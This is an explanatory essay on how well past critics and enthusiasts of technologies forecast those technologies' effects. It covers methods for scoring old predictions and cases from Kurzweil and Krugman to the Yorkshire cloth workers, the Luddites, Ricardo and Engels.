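# How well past critics and enthusiasts of new technologies forecast their consequences

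## The question, and what a forecast of consequences contains

A forecast of a technology's consequences is a claim, made while the technology is new, about how it will affect people's lives, including their work, health, children and politics. People made such forecasts, both warnings and promises, about factory machinery in Britain from the 1780s, electricity a century later, television after the Second World War, and then the internet and social media. Enough time has passed to check most of them against events. People arguing about newer technologies, especially artificial intelligence, cite this record as evidence but disagree about what it contains.

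One side holds that alarm over new technology has nearly always been mistaken. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) wrote that every technology that mattered, from electric lighting to the internet, set off a moral panic, by which he means a contagious and irrational fear that the technology will wreck society or the world. Higgins (2026), in *Don’t Panic*, calls the recurring fear for jobs "usually misplaced", and Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, offers history as reassurance. James A. Lewis, in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, treats the fear of AI as another in a line of mistaken panics.

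The other side holds that critics were often right and that the people who could have acted ignored them. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) gathers cases of chemicals and technologies that did serious harm after early danger signs, many of them "suppressed or ignored" according to UN-SPIDER's *Early Warning*, a United Nations summary. The report also examined 88 supposed false alarms and found that only four were clearly false alarms, according to PreventionWeb. Zickgraf (2025) calls Neil Postman's 1985 polemic about television, *Amusing Ourselves to Death*, "pessimistic yet prescient", and Yglesias (2023), in *Is ever-better video content breaking society?*, thinks the decades of panic over television were probably justified.

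Both are claims about a base rate, meaning how often a given kind of claim has turned out true. They are less opposed than they sound. Andreessen grants that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes, and that a panic does not prove there is nothing to worry about. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated the essay, asked whether anyone had ever correctly predicted such an outcome and, if so, where those people were in the Pessimists Archive, the collection of old technology scares to which Andreessen sends his readers. That is a fair question, and it is equally fair to ask whether a collection of neglected warnings includes any that deserved neglect. Answering either question requires counting the forecasts that came true, which first requires deciding what a forecast of this sort contains.

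### What a device will do, and what it will do to people

The dispute over critics and enthusiasts of new technologies is about how well they forecast effects. "Machines will record the human voice" is a forecast about a device, while "Recorded voices will empty the concert halls" is a forecast about its effects. People often make both kinds of forecast in the same sentence, and those who are good at the first tend to get credit for the second.

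Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what later happened. The hit rate, the share of forecasts judged correct, was below one half, even though Wise gave credit to predictions still on their way to being fulfilled. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself.

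Part of the reason may be that engineers can often see the next step in a device, but nobody can see the next step in a society. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Not even wrong*, compares the Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 with the rocket pack of 1960. Each could carry one person a few hundred metres. The aeroplane had a clear path of improvement through better materials and bigger engines, and Blériot flew one across the English Channel in 1909. The rocket pack could fly for only 21 seconds because carrying more fuel meant carrying more weight, and sixty years of work have extended the flight to about 30 seconds. A careful observer could have seen early on that the aeroplane had more room to improve.

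Such reasoning would not have revealed what people would want from the phonograph. Edison understood the machine as well as anyone alive, yet Evans says he expected sound recording to be good for sermons rather than music. (Evans adds in a footnote that cassette tapes of sermons did matter a great deal in Iran before the revolution, so the idea was not absurd, though Edison can hardly have had that in mind.) Evans concludes that we should judge a technology's capability and leave its applications alone, since "the use cases are subjective, but the capability is objective". That is sensible advice for an investor, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to know whether a technology will hurt people, because the harm or good comes from how people use it and what that use leads to. A contemporary of Edison who correctly foresaw a trade in recorded songs would still have had to work out how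 it would affect musicians' livelihoods.

An effect forecast can also fail because it depends on a device forecast that fails. Fortune (2026) cites the claim that truck drivers would be obsolete as soon as 2019. The claim was wrong, but trucks were not driving themselves in 2019 either, so the outcome doesn't show how driverless trucks affect drivers once they arrive. Anyone who counts this among the fears about jobs that came to nothing should note that the device forecast was the part that failed.

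### Direction, timing, scale and who bears the cost

Even a pure effect forecast makes several claims, and some can be right while others are wrong. Direction is whether the forecast named the right kind of effect, with the right sign. A person who said that a machine would improve family life, when it made family life worse, got the direction wrong. Timing is whether the effect came when the forecast said it would. Scale is whether the effect was as large, or touched as many people, as forecast. A fourth question is who is harmed, because a forecaster can correctly predict a loss but be wrong about who suffers it.

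Suppose, for example, that a newspaper columnist warned in 1900 that a new washing machine would put half the city's laundresses out of work within five years. The columnist also predicted that those who lost their jobs would be young women who would soon find other work. Suppose events then went as follows.

| | The columnist's forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Laundresses lose work to the machine | They did | Right |
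| Timing | Within five years | After about thirty | Wrong by 25 years |
| Scale | Half of them | One in ten | Five times too high |
| Who bears the cost | Young women who soon find other work | Widows past fifty who found none | Wrong |

The column can be quoted accurately to show that critics exaggerate, by citing the "half", or that they saw the truth, by citing the part about losing work to the machine. The columnist's last two errors were also in opposite directions, since the column overstated how many would suffer and understated how badly. A single verdict of "true" or "false" omits these differences, and a tally of such verdicts depends on what the person keeping it counts as "right".

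Real tallies can also obscure which parts of a forecast were wrong. Among the panics that Lewis counts as wrong is a pundit's 2019 warning of a coming pandemic that would rapidly kill tens of millions. Lewis replies that Covid-19 killed seven million people in three years. A pandemic is not a technology, but the same scoring problem applies. A lethal pandemic did arrive, almost at once. On Lewis's own figure, the pundit was wrong about scale and timing, predicting too many deaths too quickly, but Lewis counts the whole forecast as a failure.

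One study partly separated forecasts that were early from forecasts that were wrong. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy describes how a researcher named Albright had eight experts rate 100 forecasts of technical innovations on a five-point scale, on which 3 meant "Not Yet", for something that might still happen, and 4 meant "Oops", for something just wrong. The individual ratings kept this distinction, but Albright then counted a forecast as accurate only if its average rating was 2 or lower, so the final count grouped a forecast that every expert marked "Not Yet" with the "Oops" entries.

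Judging a forecast of harm requires knowing who it said would be harmed. Lewis traces the fear that automation destroys jobs back to the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century, and answers that some jobs disappear and more appear. Gavin Mueller, in a book reviewed in boundary 2, describes the Luddites as skilled craft workers who were impoverished by new machines and began breaking them only after Parliament ignored their appeals. Both accounts can be accurate, because Lewis is talking about the number of jobs in an economy and Mueller about the income of a trade. The later prosperity of the Luddites' great-grandchildren counts against a forecast of ruin for England, but not against a forecast of ruin for croppers and stockingers.

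Mueller's account also contains the word "ignored", which needs separate treatment because saying that a critic was right and ignored makes one claim about the forecast and another about its reception. A column in MIT Technology Review complains that Bill Clinton's advisory group on computers in schools included none of the prominent sceptics, such as Postman and the education scholar Larry Cuban, and that people who raise such doubts get called neo-Luddites. Treating sceptics this way may be a bad way to make policy, but it doesn't show that their forecasts were accurate, since people who are wrong also get left off committees.

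Reception affects the score differently when people heed a warning. Suppose the city had believed the columnist and trained the laundresses for other trades ahead of time. No wave of lost livelihoods would have followed, and a historian might well class the column as a false alarm, a warning of a harm that was not real. It would in fact have been a self-defeating warning, one that fails to come true because people acted on it. To tell the two apart, the historian needs the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the warning. Judging the machine's effects also requires a counterfactual, since the laundresses might have lost work for other reasons.

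### Critics, enthusiasts and dismissers

In this report, a critic is someone who forecast that a technology would do harm, an enthusiast someone who forecast that it would do great good, and a dismisser someone who forecast that it would fail or matter little. These labels describe forecasts more than people, and one person can make all three kinds at different times.

Dismissers are easy to confuse with critics because both sound negative, but they make different claims. Evans observes that when people call an invention a toy, they mean either that it does not work or that it will not matter even if it does. Both amount to saying that nothing will change, whereas critics and enthusiasts agree that a great deal will. Rob Horning, in *The postman always rings twice*, remarks that some of the most strident critics of technology unintentionally end up among its most insistent boosters.

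People often cite popular lists of bad predictions as proof that those who doubt technology look foolish later. Scientific American's *Use It Better* lists nineteen quotations as the worst technology predictions of all time. That count leaves out Bill Gates's supposed remark that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody, because the columnist admits there is no evidence for it. In six of the nineteen, someone dismisses a technology. For example, a federal communications commissioner sees practically no chance that satellites will improve American telephone or television service, and Britain's chief Post Office engineer says he has no need of the telephone because he has plenty of messenger boys. In three more, Gates promises too much, for instance that spam would be solved within two years. The other ten concern Apple. Nearly all are predictions of its doom, and one is the columnist's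 own forecast that Apple would probably never make a phone. In total, sixteen of the nineteen are claims that something will fail or will not happen.

None of the predictions on the list is about harm to people. The list does show that clever and well-placed people underestimate new products, but it isn't evidence about the people who feared them. One entry helps the critics a little. Darryl Zanuck, who ran the film studio 20th Century Fox, said in 1946 that people would soon get tired of staring at a plywood box every night. Critics of television worried that people would not get tired of it, so they could be right only if Zanuck was wrong.

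Such lists fill up with dismissals because sales figures can refute a dismissal in one sentence, and the result is funny. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, wrote in 1995 that the internet would collapse in 1996. When it didn't, he put the column through a blender in front of a conference and drank it. Testing a claim that television makes children more violent, by contrast, takes decades of research. The lists also give a lopsided idea of where forecasters go wrong. In Wise's American sample, predictions that things would stay as they were did neither significantly better nor significantly worse than predictions of change.

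Catalogues of failed alarms also include entries that are not about new technologies. Besides the pandemic, Lewis lists a 1964 announcement of an age of famine, the belief in the early 1970s that the earth could not sustain four billion people, peak oil, and the zombie apocalypse. Some of these were serious forecasts that failed badly, but they were mostly about scarcity, and a mistaken forecast about the food supply is little evidence of how reliable people were when they worried about looms or television sets. Lewis does not count nuclear weapons among the false alarms, because he regards them as a real existential danger and the template for the imaginary ones.

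### The five test cases

Factory machinery, electricity, television and the internet are old enough for their effects to have appeared and for historians and economists to have had time to measure them. Each also drew forecasts of both harm and good, which not every important invention did. In a New York Times essay that Currier (2026) quotes, Andrew Heisel reported going through more than 40,000 articles, including every headline in a newspaper database that mentioned the telephone in its first thirty years, and finding no evidence of panic. Some people dismissed the telephone, but it had hardly any critics, so it can't show how well critics forecast. It also counts against the claim that every important technology sets off a panic.

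Social media is too recent for more than a provisional verdict, and informed people still disagree about the basic facts. In *Sometimes Things Get Worse*, deBoer (2025) argues that the television panic was justified and that today's feeds are worse, because they respond to each user and so can become far more addictive. He also reports the contrary view of his friend David Sessions, who sees the present anxiety over smartphones and loneliness as the latest in a long line of moral panics, and one that now serves social conservatism. Some studies that might help settle the disagreement are still under way, and their results could change the score for social media's critics.

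## How to collect and score old predictions fairly

Marking old quotations right or wrong is quick but usually worthless, because the scorer already knows how things turned out. Scorers remember the quotations that look silly now and interpret vague ones in light of later events. In a fair procedure, the scorer chooses the sample and restates each claim so that it could be false before establishing what happened. The scorer then estimates what would have happened without the technology, marks direction, timing and scale separately, and compares the results with what guessing would have scored.

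### Choose the sample before knowing the outcomes

*Spectacularly incorrect predictions made by smart(?) people*, a sheet on a University of Notre Dame website, collects twenty quotations, including the Post Office engineer's remark about messenger boys and Microsoft's Steve Ballmer saying the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share. It credits four earlier lists. One of them, from MSN, covered the best technology predictions as well as the worst, but none of the best ones were included. Because the sheet contains only wrong predictions, its hit rate would be zero even if all twenty forecasters had been right about everything else. Another of the four lists is the Scientific American column of nineteen quotations, so a remark that appears in both places counts as only one piece of evidence.

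Promoters can use the same trick in the other direction. Dan Luu, a software engineer who scored the predictions of several well-known futurists, points out that someone who makes 500 predictions and gets 4% right has 20 hits to show. Those hits are enough to build a reputation, because almost nobody checks the other 480.

A fair sample comes from a rule that picks forecasters or documents without regard to whether they were right. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because he vaguely remembered that people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction. He used only their nonfiction, which is not what made them famous. Arb Research, the firm he worked with, searched 475 files, about a third of that nonfiction, for every prediction it could find. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Neither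 rule is perfect. Novelists whose imagined futures soon looked wrong may have been less likely to be counted among the Big Three, and Luu added some forecasters with good records from memory, which he warned could bias the comparison.

A collector should write down a rule for choosing forecasts before starting, and count the forecasts it excludes. For critics of the loom or television, the rule might be to include every witness before a parliamentary inquiry, or every article on the device in one newspaper over its first ten years. Andrew Heisel did something like this with the telephone. A collector who doesn't know how many forecasts they left out has probably chosen the rest by how they turned out.

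### Restate each claim so that it could be false

Many old forecasts are worded so that they cannot fail. Luu found that the physicist Michio Kaku often predicted that something "may" happen, which is true whether or not it does. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives a less obvious example, a 1964 prediction that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. It includes dates but no standard for how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable, so it can't be properly checked. By contrast, anyone can use a population table to check the 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000.

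To restate a claim, the scorer describes in a sentence an outcome that would force the forecaster to admit being wrong. For "television will ruin family life", that outcome might be that families with a set eat and talk together as much as families without one. If the scorer can't think of such an outcome, they should set the forecast aside and report how many forecasts were set aside.

Strict scoring penalizes people for careless wording, while loose scoring credits them with things they never said. The difference can be large. Luu gives the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of nine for a set of predictions read as written, and between seven and eight if roughly right counts as right. It makes sense to keep both scores, provided that critics and enthusiasts are scored in the same two ways.

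The scorer also has to decide how many claims a passage contains. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Stuart Armstrong, who recruited volunteers to score the book for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), counted this as two predictions. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, but questioned whether the second should count as a prediction at all. The book's total therefore depends on who divides up the passages. Kurzweil scored himself on 108 predictions, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. In a later tally he had 147, and Armstrong had 172. When counts differ this much, it is worth checking whether the extra predictions are easy ones.

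### Establish what happened

Before looking anything up, the scorer should decide what evidence would settle the claim, and as of what date. Sometimes that evidence does not exist in the right form. Muehlhauser cites a 1967 forecast that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. The researchers he commissioned found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. A scorer can still judge such a forecast by recording where guesswork was needed.

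Scorers make a more serious error when they accept proof that something exists as proof that it is common. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) marked this correct, citing, among other things, phones in shirt pockets, iPods worn on sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked that "essentially correct" because someone at a desk might have a phone, a camera, a headset, a notebook computer and a printer, some of them with more than one processor inside. Luu calls this kind of generosity "rounding up". It is easy to spot because the scorer cites product launches to support a claim about what ordinary people do.

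### Estimate the counterfactual

If crime rises after television arrives, the rise counts in the critics' favour only to the extent that television caused it. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, where a historical accident such as staggered television licensing lets researchers compare people with and without a technology. Without one, the scorer can compare towns that adopted the technology at different times, or project the earlier trend forward. Both methods are weaker, because the towns that adopted it first may already have been different and the trend may have been about to change.

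A warning may have prevented the harm it predicted, so scoring it also requires asking what would have happened if nobody had given it. The evidence often can't settle such counterfactual questions. In those cases the right entry is "unknown" rather than half a mark, which a reader will later add up as if it were a finding.

### Score direction, timing and scale separately

Scoring a prediction mostly means deciding how much error to allow. Kurzweil argues that a prediction that comes true a few years late shouldn't count as wrong, because his critics said he was off by decades or centuries, or that the events would never happen. He had bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which it must pass for a human in conversation. If one passed in 2033 instead, he wrote, he would lose the money, but his vision of the future would still be the one that came true. His argument has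 some merit. In that case, separate scores for direction and timing would show that he was right about the first and wrong about the second.

A score can mislead when the scorer combines categories of correctness and reports the total as accuracy. Kurzweil marked 115 of his 147 predictions (78%) entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", for a total of 86%. He gave both figures to Fortune (2017), describing the 78% as correct "exactly to the year", but AI for Good, a United Nations site, quotes him as saying that 86% were correct to the year.

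Luu's score for Kurzweil was 7%, or four out of 59. Counting a few arguable items raises it to 11%, or seven out of 62. But Luu and Kurzweil scored different predictions. Luu used a Wikipedia list, with target dates from 1985 to 2019, that the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited in support of Kurzweil's own score of 86%. The gap between 86% and 7% therefore reflects different lists as well as different scorers. Armstrong's project helps to separate these two effects, because his volunteers scored the same book as Kurzweil did.

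| Scorer | Predictions scored | What counted as a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* | "Correct" or "essentially correct" | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172, from the same book | "True" or "weakly true" | 42% |
| A second group, from a volunteering site | The same 172 | "True" or "weakly true" | 30% |
| Luu | 59, from Wikipedia's list | True as written | 7% |

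When outsiders scored the book instead of its author, the score fell by half or more. The rest of the fall, from about 30% to 7%, comes from some mixture of a different list of predictions and a stricter scoring rule, and we can't tell from these figures how much each contributed. The outsiders' scoring had weaknesses too, and one commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that the volunteers might not know how widely some technologies had already spread.

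The same ratings can give different scores depending on how they are combined. Armstrong later repeated the exercise with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. Luu reports that 12% of the volunteers' ratings were "true", but that only three of the 105 predictions come out true if the ratings for each are first averaged and rounded to the nearest grade. Luu thinks the 12% is meaningless because volunteers skipped predictions as they pleased. Scores also depend on how near misses are counted. Arb judged 23 of Asimov's predictions right, 29 wrong and 14 ambiguous or nearly right. Karnofsky left out the 14 and got 44%, but counting them as misses would give 35%.

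An independent second scorer is the usual protection against a generous first one, and a language model is a cheap second scorer. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had OpenAI models pick out the technology predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov and score them on Arb's scale: 2 for unambiguously right, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 for unambiguously wrong. Arb had found 14 predictions in the article and the model found 15. Ten of these matched, and the model gave seven of them the same score as the human raters.

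This agreement is encouraging, but it rests on only ten items, so one changed mark moves it by ten percentage points. The model's marks were harsher than Arb's at first, and Spicer adjusted the instructions several times to bring them closer, which may account for some of the agreement. Extraction was also unstable. One model found between six and 17 predictions in the same text on different runs, and the steadier one found between 12 and 17. Agreement with Arb also doesn't show that the model's marks are right, since Luu thinks Arb marked too kindly.

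Models have improved a great deal since, and cost is no longer an obstacle. In *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, Karpathy (2025) used a later OpenAI model to grade the commenters in 930 ten-year-old discussions for about $58. He reported no comparison with human graders, and the model already had information about the outcome when it read each comment. Anyone using a model this way should have it restate the claims in a separate pass before grading them, and test it on forecasts that people have already scored.

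### Compare with what guessing would have scored

A hit rate means little until we know what a guesser would have got. The usual correction is

S = (h − c) / (1 − c)

where h is the hit rate and c is the rate expected from guessing. Weather forecasters use it under the name Heidke skill score, which EUMeTrain's *Heidke Skill Score (HSS)* describes as the fractional improvement over a standard forecast. A score of 0 is no better than chance, 1 is perfect, and a negative score is worse than chance.

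Suppose a critic makes 20 forecasts about whether something will rise or fall and gets 12 right. The hit rate h is 0.6, the hit rate expected by chance c is 0.5, and the score S = (h − c) / (1 − c) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. An enthusiast makes 20 forecasts, each picking one of four equally likely outcomes, and gets eight right. Here h is 0.4, c is 0.25, and S = 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.2. The two have the same score, although the critic's hit rate is much higher.

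When some outcomes are more common than others, c has to account for that. Suppose eight out of ten new machines put some group of workers out of work, and a critic predicted this of all ten. The critic's hit rate is 80%, but anyone could match it by making the same prediction about every machine, so c is also 0.8 and S is zero.

For old forecasts, the chance rate, c, is the hardest number to find. Muehlhauser notes that the psychologist Philip Tetlock could calculate it because he gave his experts a complete set of answers to choose from. People writing about looms had no such set, so the scorer has to reconstruct the alternatives that people took seriously at the time, or see how well a forecast of no change would have done. Armstrong maintained that being right even 30% of the time was far above chance for predictions as specific as Kurzweil's. But when a reader asked what the chance rate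 was, the answer in the discussion was that there was no decent way to establish one. Luu responds to that sort of defence by examining the correct predictions. He found that Kurzweil's tended to be dull, such as that no giant economic collapse would stop growth, and that a guesser would have got many of them right too.

### Krugman and the fax machine

Paul Krugman's forecast about the internet is among the twenty on the Notre Dame sheet, and people still post it online to discredit his other opinions. Krugman (1998), in *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, a column for the Silicon Valley magazine Red Herring, wrote that the internet's growth would slow drastically because "most people have nothing to say to each other". By 2005 or so, he went on, it would become clear that its impact on the economy had been "no greater than the fax machine's". That forecast makes him a dismisser.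 (The title, which his critics enjoy, may not have been his. *The Official Paul Krugman Web Page* lists a Red Herring piece from that month as *Future imperfect*.)

His later comments show why it helps to find the original. In 2013 he told Business Insider that the line came from a playful piece for the New York Times Magazine, written as if from the year 2098. The fact-checking site Snopes found no mention of a fax machine in that piece, which appeared in 1996. When Snopes asked him again, he said that he couldn't remember writing the Red Herring column and must have dashed it off, and that he had been trying to be provocative "and got it wrong". Snopes also misdated the Red Herring issue to 10 June 1998, which is the day the Internet Archive saved the page.

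The passage contains two claims, and they need separate marks.

| | The internet's growth will slow drastically | Its economic effect will prove no greater than the fax machine's |
|---|---|---|
| Restated so that it could be false | By 2005 far fewer people are joining and using the internet than the trend of 1998 implied | By 2005 the internet has added no more to American productivity than the fax machine did |
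| What happened | Growth boomed, and people had plenty to say | Productivity boomed, and the internet was one possible cause among several |
| Counterfactual | Not needed, since the claim is about the internet itself | Unknown: better computers would have raised productivity to some extent anyway |
| Direction | Wrong | Not in dispute, since he did not forecast a loss |
| Timing | Wrong: no such slowdown by 2005 | Wrong: nothing of the kind had become clear by 2005 |
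| Scale | Wrong | Probably wrong, by an unknown factor, since he gave no figure for the fax |

The "probably" needs defending, because most people think the second claim is the sillier one. BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet* gives the first claim a zero but defends the economic one. Much of the evidence against the economic claim is poor. In 2014, Steven Levitt and Stephen Dubner pointed out that Google, Amazon and Facebook were together worth more than $700 billion. That valuation came nine years after the forecast's deadline, and a company's value is not what it adds to the economy, since some of Amazon's sales would otherwise have gone to other shops.

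The productivity boom is better evidence for scoring Krugman's comparison of the internet to the fax machine. He denied in the same column that a boom had begun, and Econlib (2014) quotes him later admitting that he was wrong to doubt it. A defender of the comparison has to argue that computers caused nearly all of the boom and the network very little. That is possible, but by 2005 email could do what a fax machine did, and the internet had many other uses. In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson, in *RE: Krugman critiques Dow 36K*, read the line as "a little hyperbole". He may well be right about Krugman's intent, but a scorer has to mark the published claim.

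One forecast can't give a meaningful S. Krugman's column made six, but the collectors took only the one that mentions the fax machine. Econlib (2010) finds that just one of the six came true, the prediction that raw material prices would rise. That makes h 0.17. If each prediction had been a coin toss, c would be 0.5 and S about −0.67, well below a guesser's score. But Krugman also predicted that American triumphalism would evaporate within two or three years, and some scorers might count that as correct because of the dot-com crash. Two out of six makes S about −0.33, so a single arguable item halves the penalty. The six predictions also aren't independent. All except the one about raw materials rest on his belief that the technology boom was an illusion, which makes them closer to one large bet than to five separate mistakes.

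## Factory machines, 1780 to 1850

In eighteenth-century Britain, several trades worked in turn to make cloth. Workers prepared the fibres, a job that wool workers called scribbling. Spinners twisted them into yarn, weavers made the yarn into cloth, and dressers finished the surface. Machines reached these trades at different times. Cotton factories were spinning yarn in bulk by the 1780s, but most cotton weavers still worked hand looms at home in 1820. People in one trade could therefore see what machines had done to another, and both critics and enthusiasts argued from such comparisons.

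### Petitions, replies and the Luddites

In June 1786 the Leeds Intelligencer printed *A Petition Against Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Workers, 1786*. Its four signatories, who wrote on behalf of thousands, counted 170 scribbling machines south-west of Leeds. By their estimate, one machine running day and night did the work of 20 men and needed eight to tend it, so it put 12 out of work. They supposed that the other districts together had nearly as many machines, for a total of about 340 machines and 4,000 men out of work. Assuming that each man's family also had a son with no trade to enter, they put the total at 8,000.

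The petitioners predicted that men without work would fall back on parish relief, idle children would turn to crime, and the district would lose its trade and its people. They also argued against learning another business, because nobody would feed their families while they trained, and by the end of a second apprenticeship "another machine may arise, which may take away that business also".

In 1791, as machines for dressing cloth began to spread, 61 Leeds merchants and firms defended them in a broadsheet, *Support for Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Merchants, 1791*. They argued that the scribbling mill, the spinning frame and the fly shuttle, a device that sped up hand weaving, had cut manual labour by nearly a third, and that each had alarmed workers at first but then raised wages and increased trade. They expected the dressing machines to do the same. If work became scarce "for a Time",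 they would favour local men who had not opposed the machines.

Yorkshire cloth dressers, or croppers, were among the Luddites who broke machines twenty years later. Complaints differed by region, according to Binfield's *Writings of the Luddites* (2004). The croppers opposed the shearing frame, which did their skilled work of trimming the cloth's surface. Around Manchester, crowds attacked factories that used steam-powered looms. The Nottingham knitters worked with knitting machines themselves but objected to how some hosiers, the merchants who employed them, used the machines. These hosiers made cheap material on wide frames, cut it up and sewed it into poor stockings, and they hired workers who had not served the legally required seven-year apprenticeship. The Luddites had destroyed 624 frames by the end of February 1812, according to Russell's *The Luddites* (1906).

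A Nottingham magistrate's letter in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* blames the attacks mainly on resentment of hosiers who paid below the usual price. He wrote that before the trouble began, a fifth of the frame workers in many places had no work, and corn was scarce. But the frame-breakers did not attack only hosiers who underpaid. After a raid on a workshop at Lenton, the men who worked there certified that they had no complaint against their employers, and according to the reward poster, all five broken frames had been working at full price.

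The knitters' legal campaign had similar aims to the riots. In February 1812 the United Committee of Framework-Knitters asked Parliament for quality marks on stockings, fairer measurement of piecework, an end to payment in goods, and a ban on flimsy cotton net. The committee blamed the trade's distress mainly on the war with France. Its forecasts were more about bad goods than machines. It warned that cut-up stockings would hand the trade to foreigners and that the flimsy net endangered the existence of the British cotton lace industry.

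Enthusiasts replied in the same weeks. In a Manchester handbill of March 1812, a writer signing as "An Old Weaver" told spinners and weavers that they had the least right of anyone to complain, because four times as many of them had work as before the machines. He argued that cheaper weaving would sell more cloth and so make more work for both trades.

### Ricardo's change of mind

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, was at first enthusiastic about machines. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) quotes a speech he gave as a Member of Parliament in 1819, denying that machines reduced the demand for workers. He withdrew that view in 1821, in a chapter called "On Machinery" that he added to the third edition of his main book.

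The chapter, in Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, begins with his old reasoning. In his example, better machines let the same workers make four times as many stockings, while customers want only twice as many. The stocking trade will dismiss some workers, but the employer still has his capital and will use it to hire people to make something else. Demand for labour therefore stays the same, and workers gain from cheaper stockings. Ricardo now thought this was wrong, because an employer's profit can hold steady or grow while the total output that supports the workers shrinks.

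Ricardo's example is a capitalist whose workers produce food and other necessaries. The capitalist has £20,000, with £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 for a year's wages. He expects a profit of 10%, or £2,000. In an ordinary year his workers produce goods worth £15,000. He consumes £2,000 of this and has £13,000 left for the next year's wages. Then, for one year, he has half the workers build a machine.

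| | Ordinary year | Year of building | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages he pays | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Value of food and necessaries produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Value of machine built | None | £7,500 | None |
| His profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| Left for the next year's wages | £13,000 | £5,500 | £5,500 |

In Ricardo's example, the capitalist still has £20,000 after building the machine: £7,000 in buildings and tools, £7,500 in the machine, and £5,500 for wages. His profit is still £2,000, and he has a reason to build the machine if it makes goods cheaper, because the same profit then buys more. But his wage fund has fallen by 58%, from £13,000 to £5,500, and the workers paid from the lost £7,500 have no work. Ricardo concluded that labourers' opinion that machinery often harmed them was "not founded on prejudice and error".

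Ricardo also set limits to his argument. His example assumed a sudden invention, but he argued that real machines arrive gradually and are mostly paid for from new savings, not from money already going to wages. He expected cheaper goods to make saving easier, and the added savings eventually to pay for more workers. He warned that a country that discouraged machines would drive its capital abroad, which would be worse for labour. Ricardo showed that machinery could injure workers, but he did not say how many or for how long.

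Acemoglu and Johnson think that the distress of the hand-loom weavers probably changed Ricardo's mind about machinery. In 1817 he had rejected much the same argument as he later made, when the economist John Barton put it to him. From 1819 he sat in Parliament and on its committee on the Poor Laws, where he heard much about people who could not live on their wages. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody has found exactly when he changed his mind, and his chapter on machinery uses an invented employer as its example and gives no evidence from Lancashire.

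### Ure's confidence and Engels's dates

By the 1830s the argument was about the survival of the social order as well as jobs. Andrew Ure, a Glasgow professor, wrote in 1835 that influential people blamed the factories for "innumerable evils" and expected them to cause a revolution. In *The Philosophy of Manufactures*, he forecast that these fears would prove groundless, provided ministers governed wisely. A reviewer in *The Spectator* that July respected his knowledge of factory work but found his economic views "sometimes shortsighted".

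Friedrich Engels published the opposite forecast in Germany ten years later, aged 24, after 21 months in England. Unusually for a critic, he gave dates. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, he predicted a commercial crisis in 1846 or 1847. He thought this would probably lead to the repeal of the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain, and the enactment of the People's Charter, a working-class programme that included votes for all men and a secret ballot. He expected another crisis in 1852 or 1853, unless repeal delayed it or something else hastened it. By then the workers would have lost patience, and unless the middle class changed its ways there would be a revolution "with which none hitherto known can be compared".

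Engels expected a revolution in England, caused by repeated slumps, the ruin of small businesses and foreign competition. He linked all three to factory production, though machines were only part of his reasoning. He thought such conclusions were certain, and that no country's future was easier to predict than England's. He also forecast that American manufacturers would defeat English ones within twenty years if conditions stayed as they were.

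### What happened to spinners, weavers and wages

The largest loss of work came in hand spinning. In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider report an estimate that more than a million women and children were spinning by 1750, and that their pay often made up more than a third of a poor family's income. They think the estimate overstates spinners' pay, so that share may be too high. Factories then destroyed the trade. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took 2,000 hours of labour with the machines of 1780 and 300 hours with those of about 1795, according to figures that Acemoglu and Johnson collect.

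Many former spinners took up weaving, because cheap yarn had created a great demand for weavers. Lancashire workers rioted against spinning machines in 1779 and then stopped. The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond argued that they stopped because displaced spinners could easily find work as weavers. Women who spun wool in villages without a weaving boom may not have found new work so easily. Historians long overlooked these women because most spun alongside farm work and housework. Humphries and Schneider suggest that the end of hand spinning was perhaps more brutal than the slower decline of hand weaving.

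Acemoglu and Johnson also give figures for the weavers, drawn largely from George Wood's wage statistics of 1910. The weekly wages below are in old pence, at 12 to the shilling.

| Year | Hand-loom weavers | Weekly wage | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | 108,000 | No figure | None in large factories |
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240d | Very few |
| 1813 | 212,000 | No figure | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99d | 14,150 |
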